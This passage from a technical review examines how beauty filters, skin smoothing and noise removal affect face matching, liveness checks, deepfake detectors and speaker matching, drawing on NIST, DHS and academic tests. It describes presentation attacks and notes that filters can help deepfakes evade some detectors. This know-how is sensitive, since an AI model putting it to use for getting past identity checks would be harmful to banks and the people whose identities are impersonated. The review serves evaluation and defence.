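The filters had no consistent effect on accuracy. Belle made both versions of ArcFace more accurate but made MagFace less accurate. The researchers compare the improvement to older evidence that light make-up helps people recognise a face. Glam Grain made the smaller ArcFace less accurate and barely affected the other two matchers.

The researchers overstate their results in two places. They write that the worst filters would cause about 10% more genuine users to be rejected, but their table shows increases of 8.9 and 8.1 percentage points. They also conclude that Glam Grain and Relax! You Pretty! caused a significant drop in every experiment, but two of the three matchers rejected fewer genuine pairs with Relax! You Pretty! than with the originals.

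Much of the variation may be due to chance. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the three highest-scoring of the 3,000 different-person pairs set the threshold. MagFace's rejection rate for unfiltered pictures varied by seven percentage points between platforms, more than any filter raised it. At a looser rate of one in 100, where 30 pairs set the threshold, the largest increase in rejections for any filter and matcher was 4.8 percentage points.

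### Colour, smoothing, reshaping and covered features

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025) tested far more filters than anyone before them. They selected photographs taken under controlled conditions from an existing research collection, three each of 500 men and 500 women. They applied 125 filters from the American apps Instagram and Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu. They tested five matchers and give detailed results for the best, AdaFace.

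The study's main measure, d-prime, is the gap between the average same-person score and the average different-person score, divided by the spread of the scores. A higher value means the matcher tells people apart more easily. AdaFace had a d-prime of 12.7 on unfiltered pictures. With the five least harmful Instagram filters it was still 12.1, and with the five most harmful it fell to 4.6. The five most harmful filters all drastically reshaped the face, while the five least harmful changed little beyond colour.

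Filters that cover part of the face also reduced accuracy, as Hedman and colleagues found for glasses. Botezatu and colleagues, in earlier work summarised by Ozturk and colleagues, found that covering the mouth and nose reduced accuracy most, whereas Hedman and colleagues found that covering the eyes did. Covered features are arguably the smaller problem for an identity check, because anyone who looks at the picture can see a cartoon nose, while a slightly narrower jaw is much harder to notice.

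None of these studies tested skin smoothing alone against a face matcher. The beauty filters combine it with make-up, colour or reshaping, so its separate effect is unknown. The best hint is that the Chinese apps' filters, which mostly add make-up or adjust colour, had moderate effects on AdaFace. Smoothing, brightening and reshaping change the error rates of software that detects fakes, according to *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026).

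The published error rates for the most harmful filters appear to be 100 times too low. Ozturk and colleagues report that the five worst Instagram filters made AdaFace reject 0.217% of genuine pairs when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000, and 0.393% when it allowed one in 100,000. If the scores form bell curves, however, a d-prime of 4.6 implies rejection rates of about 19% and 37%. The printed figures are therefore almost certainly proportions mislabelled as percentages, which makes the real rates about 22% and 39%. With the same correction, the five worst Snapchat filters made the matcher reject 76% of genuine pairs at one false match in 10,000, while the worst Meitu and Pitu filters made it reject only 0.3%.

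A picture that has visibly changed a lot may still match well. Ozturk and colleagues found that AdaFace's average d-prime was 8.0 for Instagram filters that changed fewer than a fifth of the pixels and 11.4 for those that changed 60% to 80%. A colour filter changes nearly every pixel but not the face's proportions. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues rated each filter's aggressiveness by how closely the filtered picture resembled the original, and this rating didn't reliably predict matching errors either. Thinner Face got one of the mildest ratings but harmed the larger ArcFace model's performance more than any other filter.

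Some identity services use software that scores how suitable a picture is for matching, but these quality scores may not catch harmful filters. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, poor scores didn't always predict matching failures. Filters could also cause the opposite error, since one that brightens the skin and narrows the face might raise a picture's quality score while making it harder to match. MagFace, which builds a measure of quality into its template, coped no better with filters than ArcFace did.

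These experiments suggest that newer matchers are less sensitive to filters, though strong reshaping still defeats them. The newest matcher tested, AdaFace, dates from 2022. Vendors may have improved their matchers since then, but none of these studies measures by how much.

### One filtered picture or two

An invented example shows why it matters whether one picture or both are filtered. Suppose a matcher gives two pictures of the same person an average score of 0.70 and pictures of two different people an average of 0.20. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. The bank accepts anyone who scores at least 0.50.

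| Pictures | Same-person average | Different-person average | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither filtered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| One filtered | 0.62 | 0.20 | 6.7% | 0.009% |
| Both filtered | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

If a customer filters her selfie but her passport photograph is untouched, the two pictures look less alike and the match score falls. The bank would reject about 670 of 10,000 honest customers instead of about 60, but impostors would find it no easier to pass.

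If both pictures carry a filter that gives everyone similar eyes, noses and skin, different people may look more alike. The bank would then accept about 34 times as many impostors who show their own faces, and genuine users would notice no difference. Raising the threshold to 0.58 would restore the old rate of false matches but reject 6.7% of genuine users.

Both kinds of filtering reduce the example's d-prime from 6.25 to 5.25, but one makes the system reject customers and the other makes it accept impostors. D-prime alone would therefore make them look equally harmful.

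Ozturk and colleagues found the same pattern with real filters. For every filter and matcher they tested, filtering one picture mainly shifted the same-person scores, while filtering both mainly shifted the different-person scores. The d-prime values were close in the two cases. This is good evidence that filters can shift different-person scores, but the error rates in their main table cover only comparisons with one filtered picture.

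Riccio and colleagues used six face-matching models to compare 3,000 pairs of faces from a deliberately diverse collection, before and after applying beauty filters. The two faces in a pair usually had different filters. All six models gave the filtered pairs higher similarity scores on average, an increase far too large to be chance. Blurring or pixelating the pictures had a comparable effect in some of the tests, so part of the increase may come from lost detail and not from the filters changing faces toward a similar standard of beauty.

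Neither team has published a false match rate for filtered pictures at a threshold set on unfiltered ones, which is the figure a bank would need. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues reset the threshold for every filter to keep false matches constant, so any filter that would otherwise cause more false matches causes more rejections instead. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it can't show how many more impostors would get into a system that kept its original threshold.

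Bharati and colleagues found that when they retouched both pictures of each person in the same style, the matchers could do better than with untouched pictures. They call this accuracy "misleadingly high". A developer who tested only with such pictures could conclude that retouching is harmless. When the researchers retouched the reference photograph in a different style from the later picture, the commercial matcher did slightly worse than when they retouched only the later picture.

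### Differences between groups of people

Face matchers make more errors for some demographic groups than for others, and these gaps persist in NIST's latest tests, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). Those tests don't involve filters, but filters could widen the gaps if they change some groups' faces more than others'.

Ozturk and colleagues found no major difference between men and women. The d-prime was somewhat lower for women with Meitu's filters and slightly lower for men with Pitu's. Both differences were about as small as the variation from one filter to the next.

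In Bharati and colleagues' results for the commercial matcher, whether retouching reduced accuracy more for women or for men depended on the preset. With preset 6, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 92.1% for women and from 99.1% to 96.7% for men. With preset 7, it fell from 98.1% to 92.9% for men and didn't change for women. Men and women had different presets, so differences in the retouching could explain this. The numbers are also small, since the women's seven-point loss was eight people out of 114.

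None of these studies breaks down its matching results by ethnicity or age. Bharati and several co-authors later acknowledged in *Demography-based Facial Retouching Detection using Subclass Supervised Sparse Autoencoder* (2017) that the 325 people in the earlier experiment were mostly white and that all the retouching was done with one program. Riccio and colleagues used a more diverse collection but published only overall averages.

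### Detecting retouched photographs

If a passport office could recognise retouched photographs, it could ask for new ones before the altered face became the reference for later checks. Bharati and colleagues trained a neural network to detect retouching in 2016, and it classified more than 87% of pictures correctly. An earlier method classified less than 50% of the same pictures correctly, no better than guessing.

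Detectors usually do well on retouching apps they were trained on, but new apps appear all the time. In 2020, Rathgeb and colleagues tested a detector that compares a suspect photograph with an unaltered one of the same person, as a border officer could do. Its equal error rate was about 2% when it had been trained on the same retouching app and just under 10% when it had not, according to Srock, Tapia and Busch (2025), in *Detection of Digital Facial Retouching utilizing Face Beauty Information*.

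Srock and colleagues reported an average equal error rate of 1.1% for a detector that examined only the suspect photograph and had not been trained on the app used to retouch it. They used pictures retouched with six phone apps (AirBrush, Bestie, FotoRus, InstaBeauty, Meitu and YouCam Perfect), training the detector on five and testing it on the sixth, for each app in turn. The training and test portraits came from different collections, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

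The method combines three detectors with two programs that rate how attractive a face looks. The rating programs gave retouched pictures higher average scores than the originals for all six apps. However, these programs contributed little to the result, since the three detectors alone reached 1.25%.

The figure of 1.1% is probably optimistic. The researchers weighted the components to minimise the average error on what appear to be the test pictures. A small change in training settings raised the error rate of their best single detector from 2.17% to 11.95%. The 1.1% figure also averages over six apps, some harder than others. With two of the detectors combined, the error rate on the hardest app was still about 5.3%.

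Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 photographs, 500 of them retouched. If its check for retouching had an error rate of 1.1%, it would miss about six retouched photographs and wrongly flag about 105 unretouched ones. At 5.3%, it would miss about 27 and wrongly flag more than 500, so over half of the photographs it flagged would be unretouched.

The original portraits in both collections are at least 20 years old, so the test did not include photos from today's phones, which have their own built-in processing. Srock and colleagues leave retouching by generative AI to future work and say the method needs testing on other collections.

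An office that detects retouching still doesn't know whether the picture will match badly, since a colour change and a reshaped jaw can both trigger an alarm. Ozturk and colleagues tried to identify the filter from the matcher's own template. They trained a simple classifier on 20 of the most harmful filters, and those that did the most damage were the easiest to recognise. The classifier recognised the Instagram and Snapchat filters every time, the Meitu filters 89% of the time and the Pitu filters 83% of the time.

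When the researchers knew which filter had been used, they could partly undo its effect by mathematically adjusting the template. If their figures are proportions, as assumed above, this cut rejections from about 22% to 1.5% for the worst Instagram filters and from 76% to 39% for the worst Snapchat filters. They had to train a separate correction for each filter, and they tested the corrections on new people but only on filters used in training.

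## How are liveness checks attacked, and how well do they hold up in tests?

The liveness check has to stop impostors the matcher can't, such as someone who shows the camera a video of the passport's rightful holder. In independent tests, the best products stop nearly all printed photographs and replayed videos. Many others let attacks through, or reject honest people when the phone or the lighting changes.

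### What an attacker can show the camera

The first part of ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks, defines two kinds of attacker (ISO, 2023). An impostor wants the system to recognise him as someone else, such as a man opening an account with a stolen passport. A concealer wants the system not to recognise him at all, such as a fraudster trying to return to a bank that has barred him.

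The simplest attack is a picture of the victim, either on paper or on a screen. Unlike a printed photograph, a replayed video shows the victim moving and blinking. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that in an online check the attacker works in private and can easily try again. Suppose a detector misses 2% of replayed videos and the bank sets no limit on attempts. If each attempt were independent, the attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through within 20 tries. Limiting retries reduces that risk but also locks out honest people whom the detector keeps rejecting.

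Masks range from rigid ones to flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head. They have the depth of a real face, and the wearer can move and respond to instructions, but they take more money and skill than a photograph.

In a make-up attack, the attacker shows his own living face, altered to resemble someone else's. This meets ISO's definition of an attack, which covers altered body features as well as artificial objects. But ISO treats a presentation as genuine if the person isn't trying to interfere with the system, and notes that software can't infer intent. Whether make-up is an attack therefore depends on why the person is wearing it. Software also can't tell whether a filter user who sends her picture through a virtual camera is trying to interfere with the system.

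Make-up also shows why ISO treats liveness detection as only one part of presentation attack detection. Liveness detection tests whether the sample comes from a living person at the point of capture, and someone in make-up would correctly pass. Vendors generally use "liveness" for the whole of presentation attack detection.

Researchers keep describing new attacks. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a dataset of a new type of mask, and *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) covers attacks that use clothing.

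Fingerprint and iris systems face similar attacks, including artificial fingers, photographs of irises and contact lenses (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). Because small differences in material can change how a fingerprint sensor responds, ISO estimates that testers could easily define tens of thousands of types of fake finger using current materials. Image enhancement is a smaller concern for fingerprints because few people want to improve how theirs look.

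### What evidence each kind of check uses

A passive check examines a picture or video without asking the user to do anything, while an active check asks the user to follow an instruction. Some checks use only the ordinary colour picture, and others need extra sensors or lights in the device. These differences matter because a filter can damage only the evidence that passes through it.

Skin reflects and absorbs light differently from paper, a screen or silicone, and photographing a picture a second time changes its fine detail. Texture and reflection checks look for these differences in a single colour image, so they work with almost any camera. They are also the checks most exposed to enhancement, because skin smoothing removes fine detail and artificial lighting effects change how brightness varies across the face. In principle, either could make an honest customer look less like a live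 person, or give the detector less evidence of an attack.

A depth sensor can measure a face's shape and so distinguish it from a flat sheet of paper or a screen. An infrared camera records how the surface reflects infrared light. A filter that edits only the colour picture doesn't change either measurement. These measurements help the bank only if its app can obtain them, and a web page on a computer usually can't. If the bank compares the depth measurement with the colour picture, a filter that narrows the jaw might create a mismatch.

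A video can show involuntary signs of life, such as the pulse or the iris's reaction to light. A head turn is large enough to survive smoothing, but noise removal could erase the tiny colour changes caused by a pulse because it suppresses small differences between frames.

In a **challenge-response** check, the app asks the user to blink or turn her head and checks that she does. Most beauty filters should not interfere with this, because they follow the face as it moves, but an effect that redirects the eyes could hide that the user looked where the app told her to. The check is weak against some attackers, because someone wearing a mask or injecting live face-swapped video can also turn his head.

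### What a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures

The third part of the standard (ISO, 2023) explains how to test a liveness check. Testers make several examples of each type of attack, present them to the system and count how many it accepts. They calculate the missed-attack rate separately for each type. The rate for a given level of attacker is the highest rate among the types within that attacker's reach, not an average.

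In an example from ISO, two systems each face ten types of attack, with 100 attempts per type. The first stops every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. The second stops 85% of each type. ISO considers the first system less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can defeat it every time.

Testers can also assess the whole system, counting only the attacks that pass both the liveness check and the matcher. A mask that fools the liveness check but looks nothing like the victim would not count. NIST's 7% limit for remote checks applies to this whole-system measure.

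In the standard, ISO warns that error rates for one set of attacks can't be assumed to hold for another. A large enough group of volunteers can represent the public in an ordinary matching test, but nobody can assemble a representative set of attacks, because attackers keep inventing new ones. A more skilled tester might also get a higher rate from the same type of attack. Even slight changes to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so in theory a phone update that adds skin smoothing could do so.

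Certificates for liveness checks are also narrow. iBeta, an accredited laboratory, sorts its tests into levels. Its *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022) describes Level 1 as basic attacks that a layman could carry out, and Level 2 as attacks that take more knowledge and specialised materials. iBeta has since added a Level 3, which the identity company Yoti was the first to pass, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

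iBeta's *Payface PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) shows what a pass covers. The laboratory tested named versions of one company's app on a Samsung Galaxy S20+ and an iPhone 13. It presented five types of attack 150 times on each phone, and the app stopped all 1,500. If the app actually missed 2% of one type on one phone, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 150 attempts. The letter gives no false-alarm rate, which iBeta put in a separate report. A detector that rejected every user would also stop every attack, so a missed-attack rate of 0% means little without the other figure.

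### NIST's test of software-based checks

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers at NIST in 2023. The algorithms had to decide whether stored pictures and videos, which NIST kept secret, showed an attack. The collection contained about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. All the algorithms were passive and used only colour images, so the results don't apply to checks that use depth sensors or give the user instructions. NIST did not test injection attacks.

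NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect well. The table covers impersonation attempts and gives the best result any algorithm achieved for each type.

| Type of attack | Pictures | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are flagged | Genuine pictures flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
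| The same, cropped to the face | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20.0% |

Even with the best algorithm, a bank with 10,000 honest customers would have to flag 2,000 of them to miss only one in 100 type 4 attacks. Different algorithms did best against different attacks, so no single product achieved all the results in the table. Most of the 82 algorithms did much worse, and NIST found notable ability in only a small percentage of them. All nine attack types had already been described publicly, so developers had a chance to prepare for them.

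Every algorithm made more errors, and some made many more, when the attacker's hands and the edges of the paper or tablet were out of the picture. The algorithms had apparently relied partly on the surroundings of the face. Background effects also change those surroundings, but NIST did not test any.

NIST also ran the algorithms that could look for people concealing their identity. On the same pictures of type 4, the best one missed 62% of attacks at the 1% false-alarm setting, compared with 13% for the best algorithm looking for impostors. NIST didn't name make-up among the attack types, so the results don't show how well software detects it.

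Some algorithms did better with video than with a single still from the same session, though NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation attack.

### Homeland Security's tests of commercial products

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products with volunteers at a facility in Maryland. In its earlier demonstration, it tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, Biometric Update reported. One system missed 88% of the attacks that used screens and printouts, while the median miss rate was 2%.

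The median active system accepted only 85% of honest users and the worst accepted 41%, whereas the median passive system made no errors. Active systems rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 but 20% of those aged 46 and over. A bank that switched to active checks because they resist filters better could end up turning away more of its older customers.

The department repeated the exercise in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems. Staff tested the active systems with live users and the passive ones on previously collected samples. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the department's requirement for rejecting few genuine users, but only one met the minimum standard for missed attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.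 Three of the six active systems met the standard for missed attacks. One of those, from Idemia, missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. Another stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

Biometric Update counts three passive systems that met the stricter goal for false alarms in that article, but *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* names Paravision's as the only one. The later article also reports that Aware's passive system stopped every class C attack, the most demanding of the department's three classes, yet failed the standard for missed attacks. It must have let through too many of the simpler attacks, which suggests that attacks that are harder to carry out aren't always harder to detect.

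### Lighting and phones

In earlier tests of passive systems, honest users took their selfies in good light with staff to help them. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems without those advantages. The researchers photographed 634 paid volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as good enough if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on all three phones.

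| How the volunteers took the picture | Systems that were good enough | Average rejection rate | Rate predicted for a typical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 4% | 1.4% |
| Office-level light, app only, no staff | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 14% | 5.4% |

The averages are much higher than the typical rates because a few systems did very badly. At the typical rates, the bank would reject 140 of its 10,000 honest customers in office light and 540 in the dark.

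One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of volunteers on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Across all the results, the phone mattered almost as much as the vendor. Phones tend to process dark pictures more heavily, which may partly explain this, but neither this study nor the department's earlier test isolated the effect of processing.

Howard and colleagues measured only false alarms, so their results don't show whether more attacks succeed in the dark. But they point out that because genuine users vastly outnumber attackers, a bank whose system rejects too many customers at night will be tempted to relax the threshold. The system would then miss more attacks in all conditions, including good light.

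### Attacks and cameras the detector has not seen

A detector may learn features of the cameras, rooms and screens in its training examples that have little to do with attacks. To measure how serious this problem is, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained each detector on one of four public collections of face videos and tested it on all four. The collections were recorded between about 2012 and 2017 and contain attacks using printed photographs and replayed videos.

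Twenty-four of the detectors were general-purpose image models that other developers had already trained on millions of pictures. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a small final step that turns a model's output into a decision. They also trained two specialist detectors for comparison. The table gives the average of the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate. Guessing would give about 50%.

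| Detector | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, a large general model | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, a small general model | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepPixBiS, a small specialist | 3.4% | 43.1% |

After training on one of the collections, DeepPixBiS made no errors on new pictures from that collection, but its error rates on the other three were 47% to 61%, no better than guessing. All four collections contain the same broad kinds of attack, so much of the increase in errors must come from different cameras, lighting and screens rather than unfamiliar attacks.

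The average doesn't show which error grew. If both rates were 32%, the bank would reject 3,200 of its 10,000 honest customers and let in 32 of its 100 attackers, but a detector that missed 4% of attackers and rejected 60% of honest customers would have the same average. ISO dropped the measure in 2017, as *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) notes, but Lorenz and colleagues describe it as following the standard. Their text also gives the average error of a chatbot-style model with no training for the task as 28.8%, while their table gives 35.3%, which matches the average of the table's four separate results.

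These detectors were trained on a single small collection of images, and commercial developers have far more data. The results are mainly a reason to be cautious about scores, including a vendor's own, from tests on images like those used in training.

Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to adjust a small part of the general model. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this within and across those four collections and finds, as its title indicates, that it is not enough by itself. Another is to add artificially altered pictures to the training data to make the data more varied. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) combines this with further training of a general model and, according to Lorenz and colleagues, substantially reduces errors on the same four collections.

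Competitions now include a wider range of attacks. *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) lists 14 classes of attack in the dataset for a 2025 workshop at ICCV, a major computer vision conference. They include prints, replays and solid masks, as well as digital fakes such as face swaps. One class, "Attribute-Edit", sounds similar to what a filter does when it reshapes a nose, so a detector trained on this class might learn to treat an honest customer's filter as an attack.

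Another approach is to model genuine samples and treat anything unusual as suspicious. *Diff-IrisPAD* does this for irises, and *DINOFAS* (2026) also centres its method on genuine faces. Such a detector doesn't need examples of every attack, which is useful when nobody can list them all. But it depends on what its developers count as a genuine face. If all their training pictures came from unfiltered cameras, a smoothed or reshaped face would also be unusual.

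## Do filters and noise removal interfere with liveness checks and fake detection?

How a deepfake detector scores a filtered face depends on which traces it has learned to associate with fakes. Software that swaps or generates faces leaves small irregularities in the picture, and developers use examples to train detectors to recognise them. Skin smoothing blends each point of the skin with its neighbours, so it can erase these irregularities along with the pores. But smoothing also leaves its own marks, which a detector may treat as evidence of tampering.

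Suppose a bank uses a detector that measures the traces left by face swapping. In this invented example, deepfakes average 8 points, genuine videos average 2, and the bank flags anything above 5. If smoothing erases half the traces, the averages fall to 4 and 1, and the typical deepfake passes.

Another detector has the same averages and threshold but responds to any processing, so smoothing adds 4 points to every video. Genuine filtered videos now average 6, so the bank flags the typical customer who uses a filter. Raising the threshold to 9 would let her through, but it would also let through the typical unfiltered deepfake, which still scores 8. A threshold of 7 separates the two on average, but they are now two points apart instead of six.

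### Instagram filters and three deepfake detectors

*A Case Study on How Beautification Filters Can Fool Deepfake Detectors*, a 2024 paper by Libourel, Husseini and colleagues at the French research institute EURECOM, measured these effects with real filters. The researchers took 232 genuine videos and 232 face-swapped ones from Celeb-DF, a public collection of celebrity interviews and deepfakes made from them. They uploaded each video to Instagram and applied one of four popular beauty filters at random, which gave them 928 videos including the originals. Each filter changes at least four of six features: colour, skin, make-up, eyes, nose and lips.

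They tested three detectors published by other researchers between 2021 and 2023. CADDM looks for forged areas within single frames. RECCE learns to reconstruct real faces and uses the differences between its reconstruction and the picture. FTCN looks for inconsistencies from one frame to the next. All three had been trained on a different collection of videos. Each detector gives a video a score between 0 (real) and 1 (fake).

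| Detector | AUC, unfiltered | AUC, filtered | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADDM | 0.91 | 0.76 | +0.1 |
| RECCE | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| FTCN | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.3 |

If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, CADDM's fall in AUC means that its equal error rate rose from about 17% to 31%. In the earlier example of 10,000 honest customers and 100 attackers, the bank would reject about 1,700 honest customers and miss about 17 attackers without filters. If everyone used a filter, it would reject about 3,100 and miss about 31, even after adjusting its threshold.

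The last column shows who would be harmed if the bank kept the same threshold. CADDM and FTCN gave filtered videos higher scores, so at any given threshold they missed fewer deepfakes and raised more false alarms. FTCN's average shift, for example, would raise a genuine video's score from 0.3 to 0.6. RECCE gave filtered videos lower scores and missed more deepfakes. The study's title therefore fits only RECCE, although all three detectors became worse at separating real from fake.

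The filters must have moved some scores more than others, since a uniform shift would not lower the AUC. This may be because the researchers pooled four filters of different strengths. They report no separate results for each filter, so a single strong one could account for much of the drop.

Libourel and colleagues suggest that RECCE behaved differently because it was trained without fake videos, and so never learned the marks of manipulation that filter effects resemble. But their table of training data lists RECCE as trained without fakes and also lists five manipulation methods for it, so the explanation is uncertain.

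This study, unlike the later face-matching study by Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues, includes no unfiltered videos that had been through Instagram. Compression alone is known to weaken deepfake detectors, so some of the fall in AUC may come from Instagram's processing rather than the filters.

### How people judged the same videos

The researchers also asked 21 people to judge 112 of the videos, made up of 28 genuine clips and 28 deepfakes, each with and without its filter. After practising, the participants watched every clip three times in a row, cropped to the face and a little of the background.

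Participants' accuracy fell from 69% on unfiltered videos to 66% on filtered ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, the share of deepfakes they recognised rose from 70% to 76%. Because half of the videos were genuine, these figures imply that participants wrongly called about 32% of the unfiltered genuine videos fake, and about 44% of the filtered ones. The filters made them more likely to judge a video fake, whether it was genuine or not. They also mentioned skin texture more often as a reason for calling a filtered video fake.

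If a bank's detector wrongly flags a customer because of a filter, the human reviewer who checks the case may make the same mistake for the same reason. The participants were not trained reviewers, though, and had no passport photograph or account history to consult.

### Skin smoothing by itself

The Instagram filters changed several features at once. In *Deceptive Beauty* (2025), Concas, La Cava and colleagues at the University of Cagliari studied skin smoothing alone. They trained two neural networks, AlexNet and VGG19, on 80% of Celeb-DF and tested them on the rest, smoothing the test pictures at five strengths. They set each network's threshold on the unfiltered pictures and kept it for the smoothed ones, as a bank that didn't know about the filters would.

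| Test pictures | AlexNet, false alarms | AlexNet, missed deepfakes | VGG19, false alarms | VGG19, missed deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 22.4% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| Lightest smoothing | 30.4% | 14.3% | 23.0% | 42.7% |
| Middle strength | 48.7% | 9.1% | 22.8% | 48.1% |
| Strongest smoothing | 57.0% | 8.0% | 25.0% | 48.4% |

The same filter pushed the two networks toward opposite errors. At the strongest setting, a bank using AlexNet would reject 5,700 of 10,000 honest customers and miss eight of 100 deepfakes. With VGG19, it would reject 2,500 customers and miss 48 deepfakes. Most of the harm to VGG19 came from the lightest smoothing, whereas AlexNet's false alarms kept rising with each increase in strength.

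These figures apply when everyone uses the filter. Concas and colleagues also measured what happens when only the genuine people or only the deepfakes are smoothed. The table gives the AUC at the strongest setting.

| Who is smoothed | AlexNet | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.841 | 0.757 |
| Everyone | 0.737 | 0.702 |
| Genuine people only | 0.639 | 0.787 |
| Deepfakes only | 0.893 | 0.671 |

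A bank using AlexNet would have the most trouble when customers use filters out of habit and attackers don't. A bank using VGG19 would have more trouble with smoothed deepfakes. According to the paper's discussion, detection also gets worse when only one side uses the filter. For each network, however, the paper's own results show this in only one of the two cases and an improvement in the other. For example, AlexNet got better at finding deepfakes when only the deepfakes were smoothed.

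AlexNet (2012) and VGG19 (2014) were designed to recognise everyday objects. The study's discussion describes the detectors as common baselines, which is more accurate than the abstract's description of them as state of the art. Even before smoothing, they rejected 22% to 30% of genuine people and missed the same share of deepfakes, error rates no bank would tolerate. The size of the changes is therefore weak evidence about current commercial detectors, whose developers may already train on filtered faces.

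The EURECOM results are somewhat stronger evidence, because other researchers had designed those three detectors specifically for deepfakes. But all three were trained on one public collection published in 2019, and neither study tested a commercial product or a selfie from an identity check. The direction of the effect is probably hard to predict for commercial products too. The same filter had opposite effects on two networks trained on the same pictures, so a vendor can't rely on tests of another company's product and has to measure its own false alarms and missed attacks. Most of the change doesn't show in the equal error rates, which rose only from 22.3% to 28.1% for AlexNet and from 30.2% to 35.2% for VGG19.

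The Cagliari team ran the same tests on morphs, where smoothing raised false alarms even more.

### Few direct tests of liveness checks

Neither study tested a liveness check, although Concas and colleagues describe their networks as presentation attack detectors and report error rates using the terms in liveness standards. The fakes in Celeb-DF exist only as video files, so the results are relevant to injected deepfakes but don't show whether smoothing helps a printed photograph or a mask pass a liveness check.

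Direct tests of beauty filters on liveness checks appear to be rare. The nearest evidence is indirect. Howard and colleagues found differences between phones in low light, and algorithms made more errors on cropped pictures in NIST's test. Neither test compared the same pictures with and without a filter.

A laboratory could run a simple experiment, recording the same volunteers, photographs, screens and masks with an effect switched on and off, and report both error rates at the vendor's usual threshold. Without these figures, a bank doesn't know whether a smoothing effect makes its liveness check reject customers, accept printed photographs, or do neither.

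### Noise removal and speaker matching

Voice checks face a similar problem because phones and call programs routinely remove background noise. A speaker matcher compares two recordings much as a face matcher compares two pictures. Noise removal makes speech more pleasant to hear, but it isn't necessarily designed to preserve the details that distinguish one voice from another.

Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, tested how removing noise before matching affects error rates. The setting was a phone call with an AI agent rather than a bank login, and the agent must tell the caller from a relative or a television in the background. Gautam took 400 real customer calls and inserted another real person's speech, at reduced volume, into the silences. Gautam then ran five matchers on clips shorter than a second. One did little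 better than guessing. The table gives the equal error rates of the other four, with no noise removal and with each of two noise-removal programs.

| Matcher | Raw audio | DeepFilterNet | DTLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM++ | 28.7% | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| TitaNet-Large | 29.6% | 33.2% | 30.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 29.8% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| TitaNet-Small | 29.8% | 34.7% | 31.3% |

DeepFilterNet made every matcher worse, by 2.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Gautam attributes this to it smoothing out fine detail in the sound that the matchers need, much as a beauty filter smooths skin. DTLN did less harm and slightly improved one matcher, ECAPA-TDNN. But that matcher had an error rate of 51% on live calls without noise removal, no better than guessing, so the improvement is weak evidence for cleaning the audio.

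The comparison is not perfectly controlled because noise removal changed how the software divided the calls into clips. The raw audio produced 7,607 clips, compared with 7,247 after DeepFilterNet and 7,971 after DTLN, so each column covers a slightly different set. The error rates are high mainly because the clips are so short. The same kinds of matcher have error rates of 1% to 2% on a standard test with recordings several seconds long. A bank that asks customers to speak a whole sentence would start from a much lower error rate, and these results don't show how much noise removal would add to it.

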